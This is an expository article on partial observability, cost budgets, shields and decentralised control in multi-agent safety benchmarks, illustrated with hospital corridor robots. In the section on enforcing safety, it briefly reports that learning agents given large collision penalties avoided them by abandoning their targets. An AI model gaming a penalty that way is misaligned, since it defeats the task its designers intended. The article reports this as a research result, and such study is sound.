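# Partial observability in multi-agent safety benchmarks: when agents should receive information about one another

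## Observations, costs and constraints in multi-agent benchmarks

A multi-agent safety benchmark is a test environment, usually simulated, in which several artificial agents carry out a task while a scoring rule counts the unsafe events they cause. The agents may be robots, vehicles, pieces on a grid or language models. Simulated robots and vehicles mostly learn through reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out which learning algorithms produce agents that finish the task without doing much harm.

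The designer of a benchmark sets the task, the penalties for harms such as collisions or spills, and what each agent observes. The choice of observations is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the agents are able to avoid harm at all. A robot that receives the position of every other robot many times a second faces a different problem from one that receives only its own bumper readings, even if the floor plan, task and collision penalty are identical.

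### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots, A and B, share a hospital corridor that is forty metres long and wide enough for only one of them. The corridor has a bay halfway along where one robot can wait while the other passes. A carries a parcel from the west end to the east end, and B carries one the other way. Each robot is an *agent*, something that receives input and chooses what to do. The *state* of the environment is everything that affects what happens next: the robots' positions and speeds, which robots still hold a parcel, and where the floor is wet. At each time step, both robots choose an *action* simultaneously (drive on, wait, reverse or turn into the bay). These actions and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on its input.

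After each step the environment returns a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and a *cost*, which measures harm. For robots delivering parcels, the reward might be 10 for each delivery, minus a little for every second that passes, and the cost might be 1 for every step in which the robots touch. Keeping the two separate lets the designer limit the cost. If the designer instead subtracted the cost from the reward, enough fast deliveries would outweigh a crash.

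The *observation function* determines what each agent receives in each state. Suppose it gives each robot its own position and speed, and the position of anything within three metres. A's *local observation* is what it receives at one step, such as metre 12, one metre per second, nothing near. A receives this same observation whether B is at metre 20 or metre 35. *Partial observability* means that the observation does not determine the state. A's *history* is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the observation function as a plain mapping from states to observations. Real sensors are noisy, so Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the probability that the agents receive certain observations, given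 the actions they took and the state that resulted.

### The constrained Markov game

The usual formal model of safe multi-agent learning has no observation function in it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the paper that introduced a suite of simulated safety tasks, set out the model as a *constrained Markov game*. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and one reward function that all the agents share. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. Each agent also has its own cost functions, as many as the designer likes, and a threshold for each of them. For a cost function C with threshold c, the agents must keep

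E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ·C(s₁, a₁) + γ²·C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ c

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action of the agent that pays the cost, and E is the average over everything random in the run. The threshold c is the agent's *cost budget*. A joint policy (one policy for each agent) is feasible if it meets this inequality for every cost of every agent, and the aim is to find the feasible joint policy with the highest expected reward. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, had earlier stated the same model in nearly the same terms.

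The formula for A's cost does not include B's action. Suppose a single free metre separates the robots and both drive into it. The crash results from both actions, so it cannot be counted in A's cost at that step. It is counted one step later, when the new state has the two robots in contact. Gu and colleagues note that an agent's action influences the others' total costs only through the next state. They defend this as realistic, giving the example of a car that runs a red light and causes traffic that becomes dangerous to others a little later.

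Each policy in this model takes the full state as input. Robot A acts on both robots' positions and speeds and on the wet patch, however far away they are. The full state does not include the action B is currently choosing, so A still has to predict it. Gu and colleagues give the standard example of why individual caution may not be enough, in which two cars both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other.

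Aydeniz and colleagues (2025), whose work Amato reviews, object that the model gives each agent its own constraints, although safety in a cooperative task is usually a property of the team. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, object that the model's policies depend on the joint state, so agents cannot act separately in an environment that only partly reveals that state.

### Acting on observations

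The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, restores the observation function. Amato's definition includes the agents, states, actions, transition probabilities and shared reward already described, and adds a set of possible observations for each agent, the observation function and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the run ends. It has no costs, so a designer who wants a safety benchmark adds the cost functions and budgets of the constrained Markov game. The inequality above stays the same.

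Agent i's policy now takes the agent's own history hᵢ as input instead of the state s, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). An agent must therefore behave the same way in any two situations that have given it the same history. If A has driven twelve metres and met nothing, it draws its next action from the same distribution whether B is eight metres away or still at the far door.

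With noise-free sensors, an agent that receives the full state at every step can do anything it could do from its observations alone, but not the reverse. Replacing states with observations therefore never adds a feasible joint policy, and it may remove some or all of them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that at least one feasible policy exists, which most formal treatments need. A benchmark designer can make that assumption false by shortening a sensor's range, without changing any cost function.

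The latest state contains everything an agent needs, but an agent that can't see the full state may also need to remember past observations. For example, A may have seen B turn into the bay two seconds ago but have nothing in range now. Many papers nevertheless define policies on a single observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory and do well only in limited cases, such as when the problem is hardly partially observable.

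However, policies that depend on observation histories take a lot of computation to optimize. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 31 possible observation histories over five steps, and so 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic policies. Two such agents have more than four billion billion joint policies. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which rules out any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a worst-case result, and practical algorithms search for good policies instead of optimal ones.

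A Dec-POMDP gives the whole team one reward. If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a *partially observable stochastic game*. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein developed an exact algorithm for these games in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. It finds an optimal joint solution when the agents share the same payoffs, but when their payoffs differ, "optimal" has no single meaning, because what is best for one agent may be bad for another.

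The rewards also determine whether a setting is cooperative, competitive or mixed. It is *cooperative* if all agents have the same reward, as when one hospital owns both robots and counts parcels delivered. It is *competitive* if one agent's gain is another's loss, as when two couriers race for a single parcel. It is *mixed* if the agents' interests only partly conflict, as when two firms share the corridor and each wants its own parcels through first, but neither wants a wrecked robot. Costs are separate from this classification, so agents with opposed rewards may still have to respect a common limit. Constrained Markov games have long covered such cases. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a two-player zero-sum game in which neither player's actions affect the other's state, but a constraint links their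 decisions.

### Speed limits, wet floors and collisions

Safety rules differ in what an agent must observe to keep them. Some concern the agent's own body. In the velocity tasks of Ji and colleagues, the cost depends on how fast the robot moves across the plane, so a robot with a body to itself needs only a speedometer. In the multi-agent versions, several agents drive different joints of one body, so whether an agent keeps to the speed limit depends partly on what the others do. Other rules concern fixed objects, such as hazard zones the robot should not enter, pillars it should not touch and fragile vases it should not knock. To keep these rules, the robot needs a map or a sensor that reaches far enough for it to stop or turn in time. The wet patch in the corridor is also a fixed hazard. It may be hard to see, but a robot that has found it once can remember where it is.

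An *inter-agent constraint* is a rule whose violation depends on the state or action of another agent. A simple example is "do not collide", which is commonly written as a requirement that the distance between two agents never fall below a safety margin. Unlike a wet patch, robot B moves, so robot A's memory of its position becomes outdated. B also follows its own policy, which may respond to A. A cannot always keep the rule alone, because B may drive into A after A has stopped, causing a collision that is not A's fault. Whether A can keep such a rule without observing B depends on what else A can rely on, including B's behaviour.

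### Budgets and prohibitions

In this literature, "safe" can mean either that no accidents occur or, in the constrained Markov game, that expected cost stays within the budget. A policy can easily meet the second standard and fail the first. Suppose each crash costs 1, the robots crash at most once per run, there is no discounting and the budget is 0.05. A joint policy that crashes in one run out of twenty is then safe by definition. With discounting, the timing of a crash also matters. If γ is 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a crash at the start, even though it does the same damage. Ji and colleagues set the limit at 25 in comparisons of algorithms. That makes sense for costs that accumulate step by step, such as time spent over a speed limit, but would make little sense for fatal accidents.

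The stricter meaning is that the violation never happens. Kushwaha and colleagues call such rules instantaneous constraints, because they must hold at every time step. Their examples include the minimum distance between vehicles and a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, where a single violation can ruin the hardware. Shields, which filter out unsafe actions before an agent chooses, are designed for this kind of safety.

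If costs cannot be negative, the meanings coincide when the budget is exactly zero, because that budget allows no violation with a positive probability. A benchmark cannot establish that the probability is zero, however, because it samples a finite number of runs. A thousand independent runs without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of about three in a thousand.

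When the budget is positive, the best policy for a single agent under cost constraints may have to randomise, a 1999 result of Eitan Altman's that Kushwaha and colleagues recall. Suppose a short cut over the wet patch costs 1 and the budget is 0.5. To use its full budget, the robot takes the short cut on half its runs, chosen at random. This is harmless when the robot is alone, but if another robot must predict what it will do, the randomness adds uncertainty that no sensor reading of the present state can remove, unless both robots use the same random draw.

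The strict reading also needs care when observations are partial. Ahmad and colleagues require their safety conditions to hold at every moment of every run, but they define each condition on the agent's observation, which contains its own state and the visible parts of the others. An unseen agent therefore adds no condition until it comes into view. They also assume that each condition is satisfied when it first applies. This assumption is reasonable on a road with long sight lines, but in the corridor it excludes the worst case, in which B appears three metres ahead and neither robot can slow down in time.

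### Sensing, messages and inference

Robot A can get information about robot B through *inter-agent sensing* or through a *message*. In inter-agent sensing, a camera, a laser scanner or the simulator's code gives A the position or speed of B, without B having to do anything. A message can include information that A's sensors would not pick up, such as B's destination or what B sees around a bend, but A depends on B to send it and to be truthful.

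A designer can model messages in an ordinary Dec-POMDP by adding them to the actions and observations and subtracting any penalty for sending them from the reward. Amato cites a theorem that if communication is instant, noiseless and carries no penalty, a cooperative team does best when every agent sends its observations to all the others at every step. The problem then becomes one that a single controller with everyone's observations could solve. That controller may still lack the full state. For example, if neither robot's sensors reach the wet patch, the robots can't locate it by communicating.

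Bandwidth is limited in practice, so researchers study which messages are worth sending. In Variance Based Control, one method that Amato describes, an agent requests information only if its two best actions are close in value, and the other agents reply only if their reply would change that comparison. The same principle applies to sensing, because information about another agent is useful to the extent that it could change what the recipient does.

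The remaining source is *inference from history*. If A last saw B turning into the bay and nothing has come out since, B is probably still there. If the parcel that B was to collect has gone, B has probably been past. Amato uses the term "implicit communication" for cases where one agent's actions inform another through the second agent's observations. De La Fuente and colleagues write the result of the inference as a belief, which is the probability of each state given an agent's past observations and actions.

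To compute that belief, A needs a good memory and a model of B's policy, because the chance that B is still in the bay depends on how B behaves in bays. Inference therefore works best between agents that trained together or follow a *convention*, a rule fixed in advance that lets them coordinate without observing one another. It works worst with a partner that is new or still learning. A camera can show A where B is now without a model of B's policy, though such a model would still help A predict where B will be in five seconds.

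### Training with more information than the agents will have

Agents trained in a simulator can learn from information that they will not have afterwards. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) classifies training schemes by whether agents need information from others while their policies are being updated, and whether they need outside information when they act. The most common scheme is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's history, actions and observations, and often the full state. After training, each agent acts on its own history.

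The extra information helps the algorithm search. Given both robots' positions, it can discover a plan that works well: A drives straight to the bay while B waits thirty seconds at its own end, then A stays in the bay until B has passed. The robots can carry this out with three-metre sensors and a clock. But the algorithm chooses among policies that take hᵢ as input, and training does not enlarge that set. If the right action for A depends on whether B is at metre 20 or metre 35, and A's history is the same in both cases, no amount of training on B's true position will make A act differently.

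A central controller that receives everyone's observations has far more possible policies than decentralised agents do. In Amato's example, four agents each have four actions and five possible observations over ten steps. The number of decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of central policies has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits. Most central policies therefore have no decentralised equivalent. Under full observability this difficulty disappears, because each agent can compute the joint action from the state and carry out its own part.

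Information available only in training can even mislead agents. Many of these algorithms train a second function, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used to adjust which actions the policy favours. Designers have often given the critic the true state, believing that this solves partial observability. Amato argues that such critics are unsound in general and illustrates the problem with Dec-Tiger, a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agents can open a door or listen, and listening gives an unreliable clue. There are only two states, so a critic that takes only the state as input has just two values. Those values don't rise as the agents gather clues, so listening appears to have no benefit, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

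The safe action in a corridor often gathers information, as listening does. A robot that slows down before the blind end of the bay trades time for information, but a critic that already has B's position registers only the lost time. Critics that take both the histories and the state avoid this bias, and according to Amato they often perform best. They are used only in training, however, so A still has only its own history to act on at the bay.

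## When an agent can keep a constraint that involves another agent

After training, each robot acts on its own history alone. Whether that is enough to prevent collisions depends on which joint actions are safe in each state and which states a robot can tell apart. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) makes this condition precise for strict rules, which allow no violations. The paper's model lists the possible next states for each state and joint action but omits their probabilities, because any positive probability of a violation breaks a strict rule.

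### Actions that are safe now and later

A joint action can be harmless at one step and still make a later collision unavoidable. If two robots are rolling towards each other half a metre apart and neither can brake in that distance, they will collide whatever they do next.

To catch such cases, a standard algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states. It marks them as unsafe, and in every other state it keeps only the joint actions that cannot lead to a marked state. If a state has no joint actions left, the algorithm marks it too and rechecks the others, since actions it kept earlier may now lead to a marked state. With finitely many states, this process must end. The joint actions that remain in state s form the set Safe(s).

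If the run starts in an unmarked state, a single controller that observes the full state can avoid violations forever by always choosing a joint action from Safe(s). Any joint action outside Safe(s) has some chance of leading to a state from which the agents cannot rule out a violation.

### The product condition

Separate robots cannot pick a joint action together. Each receives its own observation and chooses alone, so the designer has to give agent i a set of allowed actions Dᵢ(o) for each observation o. Agents without memory can keep the constraint exactly when the designer can find non-empty sets such that, in every state s that the agents can reach while using them, and for all observations o₁, …, oₙ that they may receive there,

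D₁(o₁) × … × Dₙ(oₙ) ⊆ Safe(s)

The product on the left contains every combination of one allowed action per agent. All of these combinations must be safe, because no agent knows which allowed actions the others are picking.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate this on a three-by-three grid, with one agent in the top left corner and one in the top right. They collide if the left agent moves right while the right agent moves left. The left agent may have both "right" and "down" in its set if the right agent has only "down", or the right agent may have both "left" and "down" if the left agent has only "down". Three of the four combinations of moves are safe, but no pair of sets allows all three without also allowing the collision. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which agent gets the second action.

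The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For any memoryless policies that never cause a violation, let Dᵢ(o) be the set of actions that agent i chooses with positive probability after observing o. If the agents randomise independently, every combination of these actions can occur, so every combination must be in Safe(s). Randomness therefore never makes it possible to satisfy a strict rule that deterministic policies cannot satisfy, because each agent could always use the same action from each of its sets and the rule would still hold.

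Partial observability matters because an agent must use the same set of actions in all states that look the same to it. Suppose two agents each choose left or right. They must choose the same side in one state and opposite sides in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. A plan that fixes agent 1's choice at left and relies on agent 2 to adapt fails, because agent 2 does not know which state it is in. The plan works if agent 2 always goes left and agent 1 adapts. One informed agent is enough here, as long as the plan makes that agent responsible for adapting. If neither agent can tell the states apart, no pair of fixed choices is safe in both.

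Hidden information does no harm if it would not change which actions are safe. In one of Melcer and colleagues' test environments, agents on a grid observe each other only up to two squares away, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Agents farther apart than that can't collide in a single move. The states that an agent can't tell apart therefore allow the same actions, and the product condition holds without memory.

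The condition is also easy to meet if every agent can stand still safely. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested shields on two agents moving at random through a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 73 per cent of runs ended in a collision. A conservative shield, which often forced the agents to stay put, eliminated collisions whatever the agents could observe, but both agents reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented all collisions, and the agents succeeded in 91 per cent of runs when they could observe neighbouring squares, but in 30 per cent when they could not. In a third of the runs without that information, the shield had no action it could guarantee was safe. Testing whether a constraint is satisfiable is therefore informative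 only if the agents must also achieve some minimum task performance, or if waiting is impossible or unsafe.

### Adding memory

To extend the test to agents with memory, the designer replaces each observation with a history. The agents can keep the constraint from their local histories exactly when non-empty sets Dᵢ(hᵢ) exist such that, for every state s that can occur together with the histories h₁, …, hₙ,

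D₁(h₁) × … × Dₙ(hₙ) ⊆ Safe(s)

Memory can only help, because an agent is free to ignore it. Sometimes one step of history is enough. In another environment of Melcer and colleagues, the agents have momentum but observe only positions. The safe actions depend on speed, which can't be determined from a single position. An agent that also remembers the previous position can work out the speed.

Yang and Yoshida give a more extreme example, in which two "blind" agents receive the same observation at every step. Without memory, each can only repeat one choice, and no choice is guaranteed to be safe in combination with the other's. With a counter, both can follow a fixed sequence of moves to their targets without colliding. The counter helps because the other agent is following the same plan, even though it doesn't indicate where that agent is.

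A single agent facing a strict rule needs its history only to work out which states are possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem that if an agent can stay safe when it assigns certain probabilities to a set of states, it can stay safe under any other positive probabilities on the same set. A designer therefore needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. With several agents, agent A must also consider which histories agent B may have had, because B's next action depends on B's history.

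### What the other agents may do

So far the designer has chosen all the agents' sets together. Melcer and colleagues state this assumption. Their method produces a protocol for the whole system, and the guarantee holds only if every agent follows it. The assumption is reasonable when one hospital programs both robots, but poor when another company's robot, a person or a hostile agent may be in the corridor.

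The alternative is to let the other agents do anything. In the backward calculation, an action of A then counts as safe in a state only if no action by B could lead to a marked state, and the algorithm marks every state in which A has no safe action. B becomes part of the environment, which leaves a single-agent problem. Carr and colleagues prove that, for rules about states to avoid, a shield remains valid if its model includes transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. Including every conceivable move by B is therefore safe, though it may make A very cautious.

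Under this assumption, robot A usually cannot guarantee that no collision will occur, however good its sensors are, because B can drive into A after A has stopped. The designer can limit what B may do, for example by assuming that B never reverses, or change the rule so that a collision counts against A only if A was moving. With the changed rule, A always complies while it is stationary, and its sensors determine how often it can move without risking a violation.

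A designer should decide which assumption applies before asking whether the agents observe enough. Two robots that follow the same timetable may be safe with sensors that reach only three metres, but even perfect sensors may not prevent a crash if one robot is trying to cause it.

### A crossing with a robot that never stops

Suppose A has to cross a side corridor used by a floor-cleaning robot that never stops. In each round, the cleaner occupies the crossing with probability 0.2, independently of earlier rounds. A has a new parcel each round and either goes or waits. If A goes while the cleaner is there, they collide.

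If A has no sensor, it can't tell whether the crossing is occupied. Waiting is safe in either case, but going is safe only when the crossing is free. If A may never collide, it must therefore wait forever.

With a budget of 0.05 expected collisions per round, A can sometimes go without knowing whether the crossing is free. If it goes in a random fraction p of rounds, it collides in 0.2p of all rounds and crosses safely in 0.8p. The budget limits p to 0.25, which gives at most 0.20 safe crossings per round. With a perfect sensor, A goes exactly when the crossing is free, so it crosses in 0.80 of rounds and never collides.

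Real sensors sometimes miss things, so let m be the probability that the sensor reads "clear" when the cleaner is there, and assume it never gives a false alarm. If A goes on every clear reading, it collides in 0.2m of rounds, which is within the budget if m is at most 0.25. A sensor that misses one cleaner in four therefore gives A as many safe crossings as a perfect one. If m is higher, A has to ignore some clear readings, and its safe crossings fall to 0.2/m per round. When m is 1, the sensor always reads "clear", and A gets the same result as a blind robot.

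| What A can observe | Collisions allowed per round | When A goes | Safe crossings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Never | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | In 25% of rounds, at random | 0.20 |
| Sensor that misses 50% | 0.05 | On half of clear readings | 0.40 |
| Sensor that misses 25% | 0.05 | On every clear reading | 0.80 |
| Sensor that misses 25% | 0 | Never | 0 |
| Perfect sensor | 0 | On every clear reading | 0.80 |

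The choice between a budget and a prohibition also determines how good the agents' sensors have to be. With a budget, a mediocre sensor can be as useful to A as a perfect one, but under a prohibition even a sensor that misses one cleaner in a million is useless, because a clear reading never rules out a collision.

Memory does not help the blind robot here, because earlier rounds contain no information about the present one. But suppose the cleaner still uses the crossing in 20 per cent of rounds, now exactly every fifth round. A robot with a clock and the cleaner's timetable can cross in the other four. Even without a sensor, it gets 0.80 safe crossings per round and no collisions.

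### Conventions as a substitute for sensing

The cleaner never yields, so A has to do all the adjusting. Suppose instead that A shares the crossing with robot B, which can also wait, and that both robots are there in every round. They collide only if both go. As with the two agents on the grid, three of the four joint actions are safe, and the robots need a rule that decides which of them may go. Under the rule "A goes first", A goes and B waits, so they avoid a collision even though neither observes the other. If B needs a turn too, A can go in odd rounds and B in even ones.

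Identical policies that randomise independently can't get one robot across in every round without collisions. If each robot goes with probability p, they collide with probability p². Ruling out collisions requires p to be zero, and then neither robot moves. With a budget of 0.05, p can rise to about 0.22, and exactly one robot crosses in about 35 per cent of rounds. The convention gets one robot across every time, with no collisions.

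This matters for learning algorithms that train one network and copy it into every agent. If the copies receive identical observations, they behave like the identical robots at the crossing, so something must break the symmetry. Each agent's observation can include an identity number, or the robot's own heading if the rule is that eastbound traffic goes first. The robots can also use a shared random draw, such as a coin toss that both look up, with A going on heads and B on tails.

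A convention has drawbacks. Under strict alternation, B waits through every odd round even when A is at the other end of the building. If B could observe that A was away, it would use those rounds. The robots' clocks must also agree, and each robot must know whether it is A or B. Most importantly, a convention works only if the other agent follows it, so it offers no protection against the cleaner.

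### Co-observability

Control theorists have a closely related condition for systems in which several controllers, called supervisors, control one process. They describe the process, or "plant", as a finite automaton that generates events one at a time. Each supervisor observes some of the events and can block some of them, but the supervisors do not communicate. An event happens only if no supervisor blocks it. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for local supervisors to keep the whole system's behaviour within a required range.

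Their central notion is *co-observability*. If an event that some supervisor can block would make a legal sequence of events illegal, at least one supervisor able to block that event must be able to tell from the events it has observed that it has to block it. More exactly, the event must not be legal after any legal sequence that looks the same to that supervisor.

In the hospital corridor, B may not enter while A is inside. A knows when it is in the corridor but can't stop B. B can avoid a violation by waiting, but without a sensor it can't distinguish "A has entered" from "nothing has happened", after which it may legally enter. The rule is therefore not co-observable. If the hospital installs an automatic door at B's end with a camera on the corridor, the door can detect A and block B, so the rule becomes co-observable even though B still can't detect A. A benchmark designer can likewise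 make a constraint satisfiable by giving the information to an agent that can act on it.

*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) restates the existence theorem for two supervisors. For rules such as "do not collide", where every beginning of a legal sequence is also legal, supervisors that allow exactly the legal behaviour exist if and only if that behaviour is co-observable and *controllable*. Behaviour is controllable if events that no supervisor can block never turn a legal sequence into an illegal one. If a robot might ram others and no supervisor can stop it, this condition fails whatever the supervisors observe.

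Co-observability is stricter than the product condition because "exactly" requires the supervisors to prevent every illegal event without blocking any legal one. A blind B that never enters the corridor prevents all collisions, but it gives up entries that would have been legal. In the more general problem, the system may do nothing illegal but must still be able to do everything in a smaller set, which Rudie and Willems describe as the minimally adequate behaviour. A benchmark with a cost limit and a minimum task score has a similar structure.

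### Questions that no algorithm can settle

If the agents have no memory, a computer can always determine whether a strict constraint is satisfiable, since there are only finitely many deterministic joint policies to try. The same is true for histories of any fixed length. If runs can go on indefinitely and memory has no limit, there may be no algorithm that can determine this.

In the supervisory model, whether the problem is decidable depends on whether the agents must be able to finish their task. Two robots that stop nose to nose in the corridor satisfy "do not collide" but never deliver their parcels. Rohloff and Lafortune (2003), in *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, compare versions of the problem with both an upper and a lower limit on behaviour. With decentralised supervisors, the problem is decidable if they only have to ensure safety within those limits.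 If every partial run must also be able to reach completion, it is undecidable, even with two supervisors.

Whether agents can recognise a violation can be undecidable even if they only have to do so afterwards. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, introduced *joint observability*, which holds if the observers' combined records always show whether a behaviour was good or bad. Checking this is decidable for one observer but undecidable for two or more, and Tripakis used this result to prove that a related decentralised control problem is also undecidable. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, gives a different proof and sets out the assumptions. Finite automata describe both the possible behaviours and the good ones. Each observer has unlimited memory, records every event it sees, and sends its record to a central point only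 at the end. The observers have no synchronised clocks, so if one sensor registers A entering a room and another registers B entering, their combined records do not show who entered first.

This theorem applies less directly to benchmarks because its model has no clocks, while most simulators advance all agents in step and stop after a fixed number of steps. Tripakis also identifies a decidable case, in which swapping two neighbouring events that have no observer in common always gives another possible behaviour of the system.

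Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, set a stricter requirement that is easier to check. For every behaviour, at least one observer must be able to tell on its own whether it was good or bad. This is decidable, and when it holds, observers with finite memory are enough. In their example of a system that fails the requirement, a behaviour is good if it has equal numbers of two kinds of event, and each observer sees only one kind. The observers could tell by comparing their counts, but neither can tell alone. Agents that have to prevent a collision without communicating must also judge alone.

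Letting agents exchange information when they meet does not always make it decidable whether they can achieve a goal. Gimbert (2022) proves in *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* that even when controllers share everything they know about the past whenever their processes synchronise, it is undecidable whether they can bring every process to an accepting state.

### How hard the finite problems are

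A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Rudie and Willems show that checking co-observability for two supervisors takes time polynomial in the number of states, if the number of event types is fixed. But even when supervisors exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can construct them in every case. If the behaviour only has to fall within a range, even checking whether supervisors exist takes more than polynomial time, unless P = NP. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) proves that checking co-observability is PSPACE-complete when the number of supervisors is not fixed in advance, which makes a fast general algorithm very unlikely.

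The NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDPs is more directly relevant to benchmarks, because the proof uses a constraint between agents that must never be violated. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* assumes a fixed number of agents (at least two), a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, and probabilities and rewards that each take a constant number of bits. In the proof, the environment picks two squares on a large board at random and shows one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The team loses a point if the tiles conflict, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not be adjacent, or if both agents have the same square and name different tiles.

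The agents can avoid every penalty only if both use the same valid tiling of the entire board, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. A run of 40 steps is enough to choose two squares on a board of more than a million squares. The problem has no other reward, so the only difficulty is whether the agents can keep the constraint when each relies on its own history. By comparison, finding the best policy for a single controller is PSPACE-complete with partial observations and P-complete if it observes the full state.

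The original proof also covers three or more agents whose combined observations reveal the full state, and the 2002 journal version extends this result to two agents. The worst case can therefore arise even if the agents together observe the full state.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) show in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the state, no agent's actions affect another's movements, and no agent's observations depend on another agent. Two robots that each know only their own position can meet these conditions if a collision adds a penalty without changing how either robot moves. A proximity sensor breaks the last condition because one robot's observation then depends on the other. The sensor can make it easier for the robots to behave safely, but the guarantee that their best policies are easier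 to compute no longer holds.

These are worst-case results, and the designer of a particular benchmark may not need a general algorithm. A single joint policy that provably keeps the constraint shows that it can be satisfied, and the designer can often write one by hand, such as a timetable for the corridor. A proof that no such policy exists can also be short, since it is enough to find two unavoidable states that no agent can tell apart using its own history and that have no safe joint action in common.

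## Enforcing safety from local observations

Agents that are able to satisfy a safety constraint may still violate it. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe, and penalties discourage these actions without ruling them out. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the collision penalty for pairs of independent learners on four small grid maps. Even large penalties did not guarantee collision-free runs, and on two maps the agents learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

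A shield blocks unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) describes two ways of fitting one to a learning agent. The shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Both methods require a model of the environment, which the designer uses to calculate backward and find the actions that are safe now and later. (Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion.) The model can omit everything irrelevant to safety, such as which robot carries which parcel, so designers can often compute a shield for a task that is far too large to solve outright. But the guarantee holds only for the model, so a shield won't prevent skidding on wet floors if the model doesn't include them.

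### One shield for every agent

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built the first shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their central shield receives the state and every agent's intended action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalises the agents whose actions it changed. In one example, an agent intends to move onto a neighbouring square where another agent intends to stay. The shield makes both stay and deducts a point from the agent that tried to move.

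They tested this with a learning method in which agents mostly act independently and consider each other only when they conflict. Without a shield, pairs of agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in testing, depending on the map. With the central shield, the pairs had none, and on three of the four maps they also needed fewer steps to reach their targets. They could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

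Factored shielding divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. An agent must request to cross from one block to the next, and it moves only if both shields allow it. With four agents in an open space, these shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training runs. The same learning method without shields caused 14,419 collisions in the harder of two layouts.

Both designs assume that all agents observe the full state, and both need something to collect several agents' intended actions before any of them moves. Dividing the map reduces the number of agents that report to each shield, but they still have to report, so two hospital robots that are out of radio contact can't use either design.

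### Splitting the shield between the agents

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) explains why each agent cannot simply use a copy of the central shield. One reason is that the safety of an agent's action can depend on what the others choose at the same moment. For example, if a rule requires an even number of agents to press a button, no agent can tell from the state alone whether it should press.

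The other reason is that a shield may need to record what has happened, and what it records can depend on actions that an agent can't observe. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and water does not always flow through an open one. An agent that sees no water coming from another valve can't tell whether that valve is closed or open but dry. Its copy of the shield may then be in a different state from the others, and the copies will classify different actions as safe.

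Local shields therefore have to meet the product condition, so that agents can choose separately, and each shield must be able to update its memory without knowing what the other agents did. The 2022 algorithm starts from a central shield. For each situation, it picks one safe joint action, then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is safe and every agent can still work out the shield's next state. When two agents compete for a square, the resulting convention gives one agent right of way, and the other has to accommodate any action the first is allowed to take.

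The shields take away little of the agents' freedom. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. On the grid maps, the central shield allowed 23.30 of these on average, and the local shields allowed 22.07. Agents with either kind of shield performed about equally well and never collided. In a task with momentum, where agents observed their relative positions but not their speeds, unshielded agents starting from random positions committed about 116 violations per 100 test runs. The shields tracked earlier positions and prevented all of these violations.

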